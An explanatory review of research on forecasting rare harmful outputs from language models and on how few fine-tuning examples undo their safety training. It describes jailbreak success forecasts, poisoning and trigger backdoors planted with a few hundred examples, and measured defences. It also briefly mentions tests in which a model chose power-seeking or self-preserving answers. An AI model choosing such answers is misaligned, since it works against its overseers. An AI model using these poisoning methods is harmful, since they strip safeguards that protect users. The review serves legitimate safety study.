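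The choice of formula matters more for longer forecasts. Biroli extended the range from 100 attempts to 10,000 and compared the predicted share of requests that had still not succeeded with the actual share. The beta method was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another, while Biroli's five-number formula was wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both. The comparison somewhat favors the new formula because Biroli fitted it using 300 answers to each of 100 altered versions of a request, which is much more data than 100 attempts would suggest.

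The most ambitious forecasts concern rare behaviour across many different requests. A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send millions, so the worst request in the test is probably much milder than the worst one after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, take the ten highest probabilities, and extend the trend. For the worst of q requests, their method amounts to

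NLL = C × q^(−α)

This has the same form as the many-shot formula with a floor of zero, but q is the number of different requests and no examples are involved. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about how models learn.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was too low in 72%. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

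But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually helpful but sometimes fails completely, and a developer would have no obvious way to tell in advance which forecasts would fail.

Those figures are for the probability of one exact harmful answer, which was usually tiny. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts of the probability that the worst request would produce such an answer were off by 17 percentage points on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

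The team also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are the instructions that set up a model for a particular job. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no prompt in the test had pushed the bad answer above 50%, the average errors rose to 14 points for their method and 18 for the log-normal method. Developers most need a forecast in these cases because they can't see the problem in the test results.

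No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the requests used to make each forecast always came from the same source as those it was meant to predict. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. A developer who sampled only short, ordinary prompts could forecast the worst response to a million similar prompts fairly well but learn almost nothing about how the model would respond to a prompt with 256 harmful examples.

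## How few fine-tuning examples undo safety training?

Fine-tuning can undo safety training with far fewer examples than a many-shot prompt needs. In 2023, researchers removed most refusals from the chat models of the time by fine-tuning them on 10 to 100 harmful examples. These counts are hard to generalize because the result also depends on how much the model trains on the examples, what else is in the data, and what kind of examples they are.

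### Ten to a hundred harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They gave each model 330 new harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmful-response rate in the table is the share of answers that scored 5.

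| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, average score | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful-response rate | Llama 2 7B, average score | Llama 2 7B, harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.8% | 1.06 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.75 | 88.8% | 3.58 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 4.71 | 87.0% | 4.52 | 80.3% |
| 100 | 4.82 | 91.8% | 4.54 | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo give the most harmful kind of answer to almost nine in ten requests. However, each curve has only four points, and nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise happened between 0 and 10 examples, where there are no measurements. The sampling error on a rate near 90% is about three percentage points either way, so the small differences between 10, 50 and 100 examples mean little.

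Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, ran a similar experiment on eight open chat models from five organizations. Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, they answered between 98.0% and 99.5%. The requests concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which the training examples covered. The effect of prompting with examples from a mix of other topics also carried over to a new topic.

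Fine-tuning removed the models' refusals with little loss of general ability. Llama 2 13B's average score on six tests of that ability fell from 55.8 to 55.1. Two annotators rated 76% of its harmful answers as extremely harmful and only 2% as slightly harmful, so the model was providing seriously harmful content as well as failing to refuse. After fine-tuning in English alone, it also answered 98.5% of the same requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

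Where the amount is known, developers had trained these models on between 70,000 and 200,000 safety examples. A test at 100 examples can't show whether the models with more safety data resisted longer, because every model ended up near 100%.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples for Llama 2 13B. With no harmful examples, the model answered 0% of the requests. It answered 93.0% with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with 500 or 2,000. Only the result at 50 is clearly between the extremes, so curves of very different shapes fit these five points. A curve in which each extra example removes the same proportion of the remaining refusals fits all five and predicts that the model would answer 41% of the requests after ten examples. An S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale also fits them but predicts 2%. Neither of the 2023 teams fitted a formula to its results.

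Qi and colleagues then repeated their experiment with popular datasets of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one dataset and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. For Llama 2, the same two datasets raised the rate from below 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%, and a dataset of questions about images raised it to 18.8%. These datasets hold thousands of examples, yet they raised the rate much less than ten harmful examples did. Still, a company could unintentionally end up with a model that answers a quarter of dangerous requests.

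In every case Qi and colleagues examined, fine-tuning on harmless data made the models especially vulnerable to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A developer who tested a fine-tuned model on only a few kinds of request could easily miss the damage.

### Number, share or amount of training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a fine-tuning backdoor depended mainly on the number of harmful examples and very little on their share of the dataset. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger and to refuse the rest, and varied the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.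 For a company that screens large datasets, the result suggests that 50 harmful examples may matter about as much among 100,000 others as among 1,000.

The clearest counts come from a version in which the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. That backdoor began to work more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 backdoor examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The share of the data needed therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest dataset to 0.05–0.09% in the largest.

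Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in pretraining, using documents that taught models to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. For every model from 600 million to 13 billion weights, 250 documents were enough, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents were not enough for any of the models.

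These results are good evidence against relying on dilution, but they do not directly measure the loss of safety training. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The data included one refusal for every harmful example, so the models were learning to make an exception for the trigger while otherwise continuing to refuse. The number of examples needed to stop them from refusing in general could be quite different.

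Share does seem to matter when the rest of the data teaches refusal. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the 100 harmful ones they had used on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Safety examples added | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

Fifty refusals removed most of the damage from 100 harmful examples, a much larger effect than refusals had at the start of a many-shot prompt. But even 100 refusals left the model far less safe than it was originally. With one of the harmless datasets, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 lowered it no further.

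A developer can train a model on the same examples repeatedly, so the amount of training depends on the number of passes as well as the number of examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to be obedient. Its harmful-response rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. With 100 openly harmful examples, extra passes made little difference, probably because the rate was already near its ceiling. Both 2023 teams used several passes, whereas Souly and colleagues used one, so the example counts are not directly comparable.

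The size of each weight update also matters. In the German test, changing it raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a bigger effect than adding a hundred times more ordinary data. In the pretraining experiments, putting more of the examples in the same update made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. If so, that number can be very small, since the ten-example attack on Llama 2 took only five updates.

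Fine-tuning on the same examples in a different order can produce a model that behaves differently. When 20 harmful examples came at the start, some of the backdoor remained after thousands of ordinary examples. Twenty at the end did not create a backdoor, but 100 or more at the end were very effective. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference.

Souly and colleagues did fit formulas to their success rates, using a program that searches for simple equations. The one for Llama 3.1 8B is

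success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of harmful ones. This is not a power law in β. It implies that a 50% success rate takes about 17 harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so the total has an effect, but a tiny one. The researchers warn that many functions look alike over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data could lead the program to a different equation.

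### Do larger models need fewer examples?

If larger models learn faster from harmful data, the counts from 2023 could overstate how many examples it takes to undo safety training in later models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful. Because the datasets were all the same size, the number and share of harmful examples rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

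Bowen and colleagues used another language model to score, from 0 to 1, each fine-tuned model's answers to 50 harmful requests. They subtracted the score the model had received before fine-tuning to get its learned harmfulness, and estimated how this varied with the logarithm of the number of weights. They repeated the analysis for two other behaviours, a political bias and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

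| Behaviour | Increase in score per unit of log model size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in a given year | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

These figures are for the end of fine-tuning, after five passes. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many weights would gain about 0.15 more on the harmful requests, which is noticeable but not huge. The trend for insecure code is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

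Gemma 2 was the exception, with larger models appearing less susceptible to harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this pattern is real at 96%, after correcting for having picked out the series because it looked unusual. They suggest that the cause might be that Google trained the smaller models on a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually fragile. Without this series, the size trend is statistically significant in nearly every test, but dropping the only series that goes the other way would strengthen almost any trend. One exception in eight also makes a forecast for a new series uncertain.

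Part of the trend may also come from larger models' greater ability. Answers score higher for being specific and convincing, as well as for complying. If two models lost their refusals at the same rate, the larger one's score would still rise more because it writes better answers. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, and propose testing whether harmless behaviours show the same trend. This explanation seems the most likely, since larger models also learned faster from examples in a prompt.

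In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size. But the larger models also trained on far more clean data, which could have slightly diluted the documents' effect and cancelled a slight increase in the larger models' susceptibility. For forecasting, it is safest to assume that the number of harmful examples needed will not grow with model size, and may shrink.

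The analysis treats each number of harmful examples as a separate category, so it produces a formula for model size but not for the number of examples. None of these experiments cover the largest commercial models of 2026, whose developers may have changed both the safety training and the checks on fine-tuned models.

### Why some examples do more damage

Fine-tuning on harmless data could erode safety training either because the model learns something new or because any change to the weights is disruptive. To distinguish these explanations, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, took two of the harmless instruction datasets from the 2023 experiments and replaced the human-written answers with ones generated by the model being fine-tuned, Llama 3.2 1B. After fine-tuning on its own answers, the model complied with far fewer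 harmful requests than after fine-tuning on the human-written ones. With one dataset, a single pass made the model slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning, but more passes eventually made it slightly less safe.

So new content seems to be the main cause. The content can be new even when the subject matter isn't, since both versions used the same questions. A model already gives high probability to its own answers, so training on them produces small updates that largely cancel out. Human answers differ in style, format and substance, and any of these differences could move the weights further.

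It is somewhat unclear what these experiments show about safety training in particular. The paper describes its two open models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the plain pretrained versions. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, the models rarely refused requests even before fine-tuning.

Fraser and colleagues also repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the data. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Most dose curves in this field use one run per dose, and a spread of nine percentage points is larger than many of the differences between neighbouring doses. Anyone fitting a curve to such data would need repeated runs to know whether its bends are real or due to chance.

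The type of task makes an even bigger difference. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B their own safety training and then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, 46.4% after fine-tuning on writing code, and 6.2% after fine-tuning on judging whether film reviews were positive. The mathematics and film-review datasets had 5,000 examples each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap between them. One plausible reason is that worked solutions train the model to respond at length to whatever it receives, while a film-review label is a short answer. Earlier work reviewed by Fraser and colleagues also found that examples with lists or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm.

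Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tried to measure the risk of each harmless example separately. They trained one copy of a model on harmful data and another on safe preferences, and recorded the direction in which each copy's weights moved. An example's risk score is then

risk = movement towards the harmful copy − movement towards the safe copy

where the movement is the weight update that this one example would cause. The score adds up the results from the different parts of the model, after adjusting for the size of the update in each. Without that adjustment, examples with short answers got high scores even when they did little damage.

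The researchers report that the scores successfully ranked examples by risk in tests on three models and two datasets, and that they carried over to models of other sizes and designs. The approach is promising because a filter for harmful text can't detect a dangerous example that contains none. However, it requires a developer to first make a deliberately harmful copy of the model.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the weights of one model, Qwen3-8B, as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights kept drifting towards the harmful copy. Most of the drift happened early in training, when the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. So the damage an example does depends partly on how much training came before it, and a short trial run could make a dataset look much safer than it is.

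### Keeping the damage down

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service controls the training method, even if it doesn't control the customer's data. Alssum and colleagues tested several methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. Dark experience replay (DER) stores a small set of safety examples with the original model's outputs on them, and penalizes the new model for departing from those outputs. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before fine-tuning, without storing any safety examples.

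The table gives harmful-response rates for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, with harmful ones replacing part of the mathematics data.

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | DER | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 500 | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 83.3% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 84.8% | 4.8% | 59.9% |

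With DER, 1,500 harmful examples did less damage than ten did to the unprotected models of 2023. The number of examples needed to undo safety training therefore depends partly on the training method, and a developer can change it a great deal. DER also cut the rate on two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% and from 78.8% to 4.0%. It needed few stored examples, since reducing them from 250 to 50 raised the rate only from 2.3% to 3.5% when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

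LwF appeared just as good until the harmful share passed 10%, and then it failed. A developer who tested it only at 0% and 10% would have had no warning. The paper's main tables list the same rates for LwF with 10% harmful data as with none, on all three tasks, so one set of figures may be a copying mistake. Alssum and colleagues fit no formula to these curves, and four points would not support much of one.

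DER's main drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the mathematics task was also slightly lower, at 20.8% compared with 22.4%. These drawbacks matter to customers, but a provider that would otherwise be hosting an unsafe model would probably accept them.

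None of this helps once a model's weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune it the ordinary way. A developer would need to change the model itself before release. Orgad and colleagues tried this by pruning, which sets a tiny fraction of the weights to zero. Pruning sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights across four main tests, which used jailbreaks other than many-shot prompts.

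Their experiments also suggest why so few examples can undo safety training for all kinds of harm. When they removed weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, the model also became much worse at producing other kinds, such as hate speech. If different harms share the same small set of weights, fine-tuning on examples of a few harms could restore the others too. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so most of the underlying knowledge was intact.

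Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back, so pruning is not a reliable defence for open models. However, some of the fine-tuned models produced text that was formatted like a harmful answer but contained nothing usable. A test that only counted refusals would have scored their harmful abilities as fully restored.

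## Is there a formula for safety loss under fine-tuning?

Researchers have fitted accurate formulas for how much models forget during fine-tuning in general, but apparently none for how often a fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests. Two theories predict how safety training erodes, one from the sizes of the training datasets and the other from the geometry of the model's weights. Both have gaps in their proofs, and no experiment has confirmed the amount of safety loss that either predicts.

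### A power law for forgetting

Kalajdzievski fitted two forgetting laws to the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. The model trained for 260 updates of 32 examples each, on either instruction-following examples or recent news articles. Training changed only the adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to each layer. The adapters came in six sizes, from about 20 million to 640 million weights.

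Kalajdzievski ran the fine-tuned model on Wikipedia articles and measured forgetting as its average NLL on the tokens that the original model would have predicted. This value is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the original model isn't certain of its own predictions. The measure counts every departure from the original model as forgetting, including improvements.

According to the first law, forgetting rises linearly as the loss on the fine-tuning data falls. On the instruction data, forgetting rose by about 0.17 for each 0.1 drop in loss. The linear fit had an R-squared (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.95 on the instruction data and 0.97 on the news data.

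The second law predicts forgetting from the number of trained weights, P, and the number of updates, N:

forgetting = S − C × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

S is a ceiling that forgetting approaches as training continues, and the other letters are fitted constants. The fits had R-squared values of 0.96 and 0.98. With the constants for the instruction data, quadrupling the updates roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. Getting the same reduction by training more weights would take over a hundred times as many weights.

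High R-squared values are easy to get here, because neighbouring points in one training run differ very little. Kalajdzievski ran a harder test, applying the fitted laws to other ways of fine-tuning on the instruction data, such as training every weight or only the top three layers. The power law still fit these new methods fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.87, while the straight line's R-squared fell to 0.19.

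The straight line's failure matters because Kalajdzievski used the line to conclude that stopping early or training fewer weights can't reduce the forgetting that comes with a given fine-tuning performance. That may be true within one training method, but forgetting clearly depends on the method too, since dark experience replay succeeded in preserving refusals.

### Forgetting text and forgetting to refuse

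Kalajdzievski fitted neither law to refusals. The only safety test used 50 harmful requests, checked by hand, on the models with the smallest adapters. The original model refused 32 of them. It probably didn't refuse more because the prompts included the opening words of a compliant answer. The table compares the refusals after fine-tuning with the forgetting that the fitted power law gives for the same adapter size.

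| Fine-tuning data | Forgetting after 260 updates | Refusals out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.97 | 24 |
| Instruction-following examples | 0.87 | 16 |

The model trained on news forgot more about Wikipedia text but kept more of its refusals. Kalajdzievski's explanation is that instruction data teaches a model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. With only 50 requests, some of the difference could be chance, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a law for general forgetting could rank two datasets in the wrong order for safety.

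The power law also leaves out the start of training, when safety can disappear fastest. Kalajdzievski discarded the first 50 updates (1,600 examples) as a warm-up period, but Qi and colleagues needed only five updates to make the same model answer half of all harmful requests. The fitted formula can't describe this stage. For the smallest adapter on the instruction data, it gives negative forgetting for the first five updates, but forgetting is measured here as an NLL, which can't be negative.

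### Predicting what larger models forget

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested whether small experiments can predict forgetting in larger ones. The team, at Apple, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They fine-tuned these on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and mathematics problems, and mixed in up to 5% of the original pretraining data. After 1,500 runs, they arrived at this formula for the pretraining loss:

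loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

D is the amount of fine-tuning text, N is now the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. Forgetting grows with D and shrinks with N and p. Because B is large, even a tiny p reduces forgetting a lot. With the fitted constants, mixing in 1% of pretraining data divides the middle term by about 2 for Wikipedia text, 5 for code and 28 for mathematics problems.

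Bethune and colleagues then fitted the formula using only models of up to 334 million weights and up to 3 million tokens of fine-tuning text. It predicted the losses of models up to four times larger, trained on up to ten times as much text, with an average error of 0.83%. A usable law of safety erosion would need to make forecasts of this kind.

However, the error is small partly because it is a percentage of the total loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. Even when the researchers fitted a version of the formula that left out the starting loss, its error was only 1.05%, against 0.49% for the full formula on the same data. The error in predicting the increase itself must be considerably larger.

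None of these models had safety training to lose, and there are reasons to doubt that the law would carry over to safety loss. In the formula, larger models forget less, but in Bowen and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally became more harmful than smaller ones. Mixing in old data may also help less with safety, since the safety examples Qi and colleagues added to a harmless dataset prevented only part of the damage.

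### The elasticity theorem

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety training is fragile because it uses so little data compared with pretraining. Since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, the paper treats training as jointly compressing a large dataset for pretraining, a small one for safety training, and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning, which it calls a perturbation.

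The theorem states that as the perturbation grows, the model's fit to the pretraining dataset and its fit to the safety dataset each change at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 1,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues compare this to Hooke's law, under which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. When two springs hang end to end, the same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. A dataset's size corresponds to stiffness and its change in fit to stretch, so size multiplied by change is the same for both datasets. They call this property elasticity.

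Inverse proportion holds in this set-up, and a simpler argument also shows this. A model fitted to two datasets together has the lowest possible total loss over both, so a very small change to the model barely changes that total. If the loss rises on the small dataset, it must fall on the large one, where the change is spread over many more examples.

But in that case the two fits move in opposite directions, whereas the theorem implies that they move in the same direction. The proof appears to go wrong by dropping a term about as large as the final answer. In an invented example of the problem, a model learns a single number, the probability of complying. It is trained on 900 pretraining examples, of which 90% comply, and 100 safety examples, of which 10% comply. The best joint fit is 82%. We then add ten examples and refit the model.

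| New examples | Change in NLL, pretraining data | Change in NLL, safety data |
|---|---|---|
| All ten comply | −0.0010 | +0.0087 |
| Five comply, five refuse | +0.0017 | −0.0153 |

In both cases, the fit to the safety data changes about nine times as much, as expected from the sizes of the datasets. Whether the fit gets better or worse depends on the new examples. So the small size of the safety dataset can explain why the fit is sensitive, but not why fine-tuning should make it worse.

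The proof also assumes that response probabilities for every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues call this the main theoretical limitation of their work. It seems minor, because the simpler argument for inverse proportion doesn't rely on this assumption.

The assumption of a joint fit is a bigger problem, because real training happens in sequence. If a model fitted all its data together, the trillions of tokens of pretraining text would outweigh the safety examples, and the model would hardly refuse anything in the first place.

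The theorem also gives only the ratio between two changes. In the formulas behind it, the change in fit to the safety data is roughly proportional to the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the pretraining dataset. For ten examples, that change is practically zero, yet ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The content of the fine-tuning data matters as well as its size, as Fraser and colleagues showed by changing only who wrote the answers.

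### Fast decline, then slow

The experiments in the same paper are more informative than the theorem. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored the safety of the two models' answers. Safety fell quickly over the first few hundred unsafe examples and more slowly after that. Models trained on more of the safe conversations started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe than the others.

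Ji and colleagues call this fast return "rebound". If rebound held generally, extra safety training would leave a model less safe once someone had fine-tuned it on unsafe data. But the experiments used plain supervised training on at most 10,000 examples, far less than commercial models receive.

Rebound doesn't seem specific to safety. The researchers also saw it when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse. Nor does rebound follow from the spring comparison. A larger safety dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which should stretch less under the same force, but the models trained on more safe data changed more. The experiments are therefore best read as a separate finding, not as confirmation of the theorem.

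Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of one small model that had more pretraining showed a similar pattern. The faster early decline agrees with the other evidence that larger models learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of models at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained the copies on each other's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes as small as 0.0002. They take this as evidence that models are harder to move away from pretraining than back toward it. A less trained model's answers may also just be easier to imitate.

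Ji and colleagues did not derive a quantitative scaling law. They left for future work how much data it takes for elasticity to appear and how strongly elasticity grows with model size. A decline that starts fast and then slows would fit a power law, an exponential with a floor, and many other curves.

### A fourth-power law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a specific formula. It starts from the puzzle of why fine-tuning on an unrelated task often damages safety. Safety seems to depend on only a few directions in the space of a model's weights, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. Because a model has billions of weights, fine-tuning on an unrelated task should almost always miss those directions.

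Their answer is that training follows a curved path:

1. Near the safety-trained model, safety loss (the rise in the average NLL of safe answers) grows with the square of the distance moved in the sensitive directions.
2. Fine-tuning starts out at nearly a right angle to those directions, so a straight path would do almost no harm.
3. The path bends as the weights change, because the direction that most improves the new task changes too. Like a car under constant sideways acceleration, the model drifts by a distance proportional to the square of the training time, t.
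4. Squaring that distance gives a safety loss that grows with the fourth power of t.

In symbols, if γ is the strength of the bending, weighted by how sensitive safety is to it, the result is

safety loss ≥ γ² t⁴ / 8, approximately

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. If the loss is 0.001 at one unit of time, it is 0.016 at two, 0.26 at four and 4.1 at eight. Springer and colleagues argue that this growth explains why safety seems to collapse suddenly. Time here means roughly the number of updates multiplied by their size, so the formula doesn't directly give a number of examples.

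However, the proof has a gap because it leaves an error term that grows with t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, it is ten times larger. For early training, which the law is supposed to describe, the proof therefore shows only that the safety loss is greater than some negative number.

The fourth power could still be right in a special case. The theory assumes that the safety-trained model is already at its best, so the loss can't go below zero on either side of the starting point, and its lowest power of t must be even. If the first step of fine-tuning has no effect on safe answers, the t² term vanishes and t⁴ is the next candidate. But even a slight effect makes the loss start out growing with t². Real fine-tuning probably has some effect from the first step, so the fourth power is unlikely to be a general law.

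Springer and colleagues' experiments did not track safety over time, so they don't test the fourth power. They did confirm that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Fine-tuning data | All weights trained | Adapters only |
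|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random harmless instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Harmless instructions chosen to erode safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

For each fine-tuned model, they calculated an overlap score, which measures how far the weights moved in the sensitive directions. When all the weights were trainable, the score separated the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, except for the harmless instructions chosen to erode safety. When only adapters were trained, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Calculating it requires the fine-tuned model's weights, so it could flag a risky model before anyone tests its answers, but couldn't forecast the damage before training.

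In the adapter results, training on mathematics or summaries left the Llama model's harmfulness score at 1.10, slightly below where it started. This doesn't support the paper's claims that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness and that the erosion of safety is inevitable.

### Safety training may flatten the curve of the loss

The theory also assumes that safety lies in a region of sharp curvature, where small weight changes do a lot of harm. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured this curvature before and after safety training. They agree that it is concentrated in a few directions, but found that safety training reduced its peak roughly a hundredfold in most layers. This makes sense for a model that is almost certain to refuse, since small changes to the weights barely affect a probability close to 100%.

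The curvature started low but rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The equivalent curvature for answering science questions rose only 1.2-fold. The share of harmful requests that models answered went from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Springer and colleagues' proof allows for some change in curvature during training, but a rise this large suggests that constants measured at the start would give poor forecasts.

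Guo and colleagues also found that harmless examples eroded safety about equally whether chosen at random or by how much they conflicted with safety training. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.70 and 1.76 in the table above, where the choice of instructions made a large difference. Differences in the models and selection methods may explain the discrepancy, but a formula that works for one of these experiments would probably fail on the other.

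Much of the safety training seems to survive this kind of damage. A small number of safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the harmful-response rate without further training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but this recognition no longer controls its answer. If so, "forgetting" is a slightly misleading term, and a law for how models lose knowledge may not apply to refusals.

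The proposed curves also have different shapes. In Springer and colleagues' theory, safety loss starts slowly and accelerates. In Kalajdzievski's forgetting curve and Ji and colleagues' experiments, change is rapid at first and then slows. These could be parts of one S-shaped curve, because the studies cover different stages of training. The fourth-power law covers only the start, while Kalajdzievski discarded the first 50 updates and Ji and colleagues' smallest unsafe dataset had 100 examples. Measuring refusals after each of the first 50 updates would help to settle this and would take little compute.

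### Predicting the next dose

The most direct test of a formula would be to fit it to harmful-response rates at several amounts of fine-tuning data, then use it to predict the rate at a larger amount. Nobody appears to have published such a test, but *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports figures that allow a rough one. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of harmful and harmless examples, a model gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time with 1,000 examples, 38.7% with 1,500, 55.7% with 2,000 and 63.2% with 2,500. We can fit simple formulas to the first three rates and compare their predictions for the fourth.

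| Formula | Predicted rate at 2,500 examples |
|---|---|
| The rate is a power law in the number of examples | 88% |
| The log odds rise with the logarithm of the number of examples | 70% |
| The rate rises with the logarithm of the number of examples | 68% |
| Each extra example removes the same proportion of the remaining safe answers | 68% |
| Measured rate | 63.2% |

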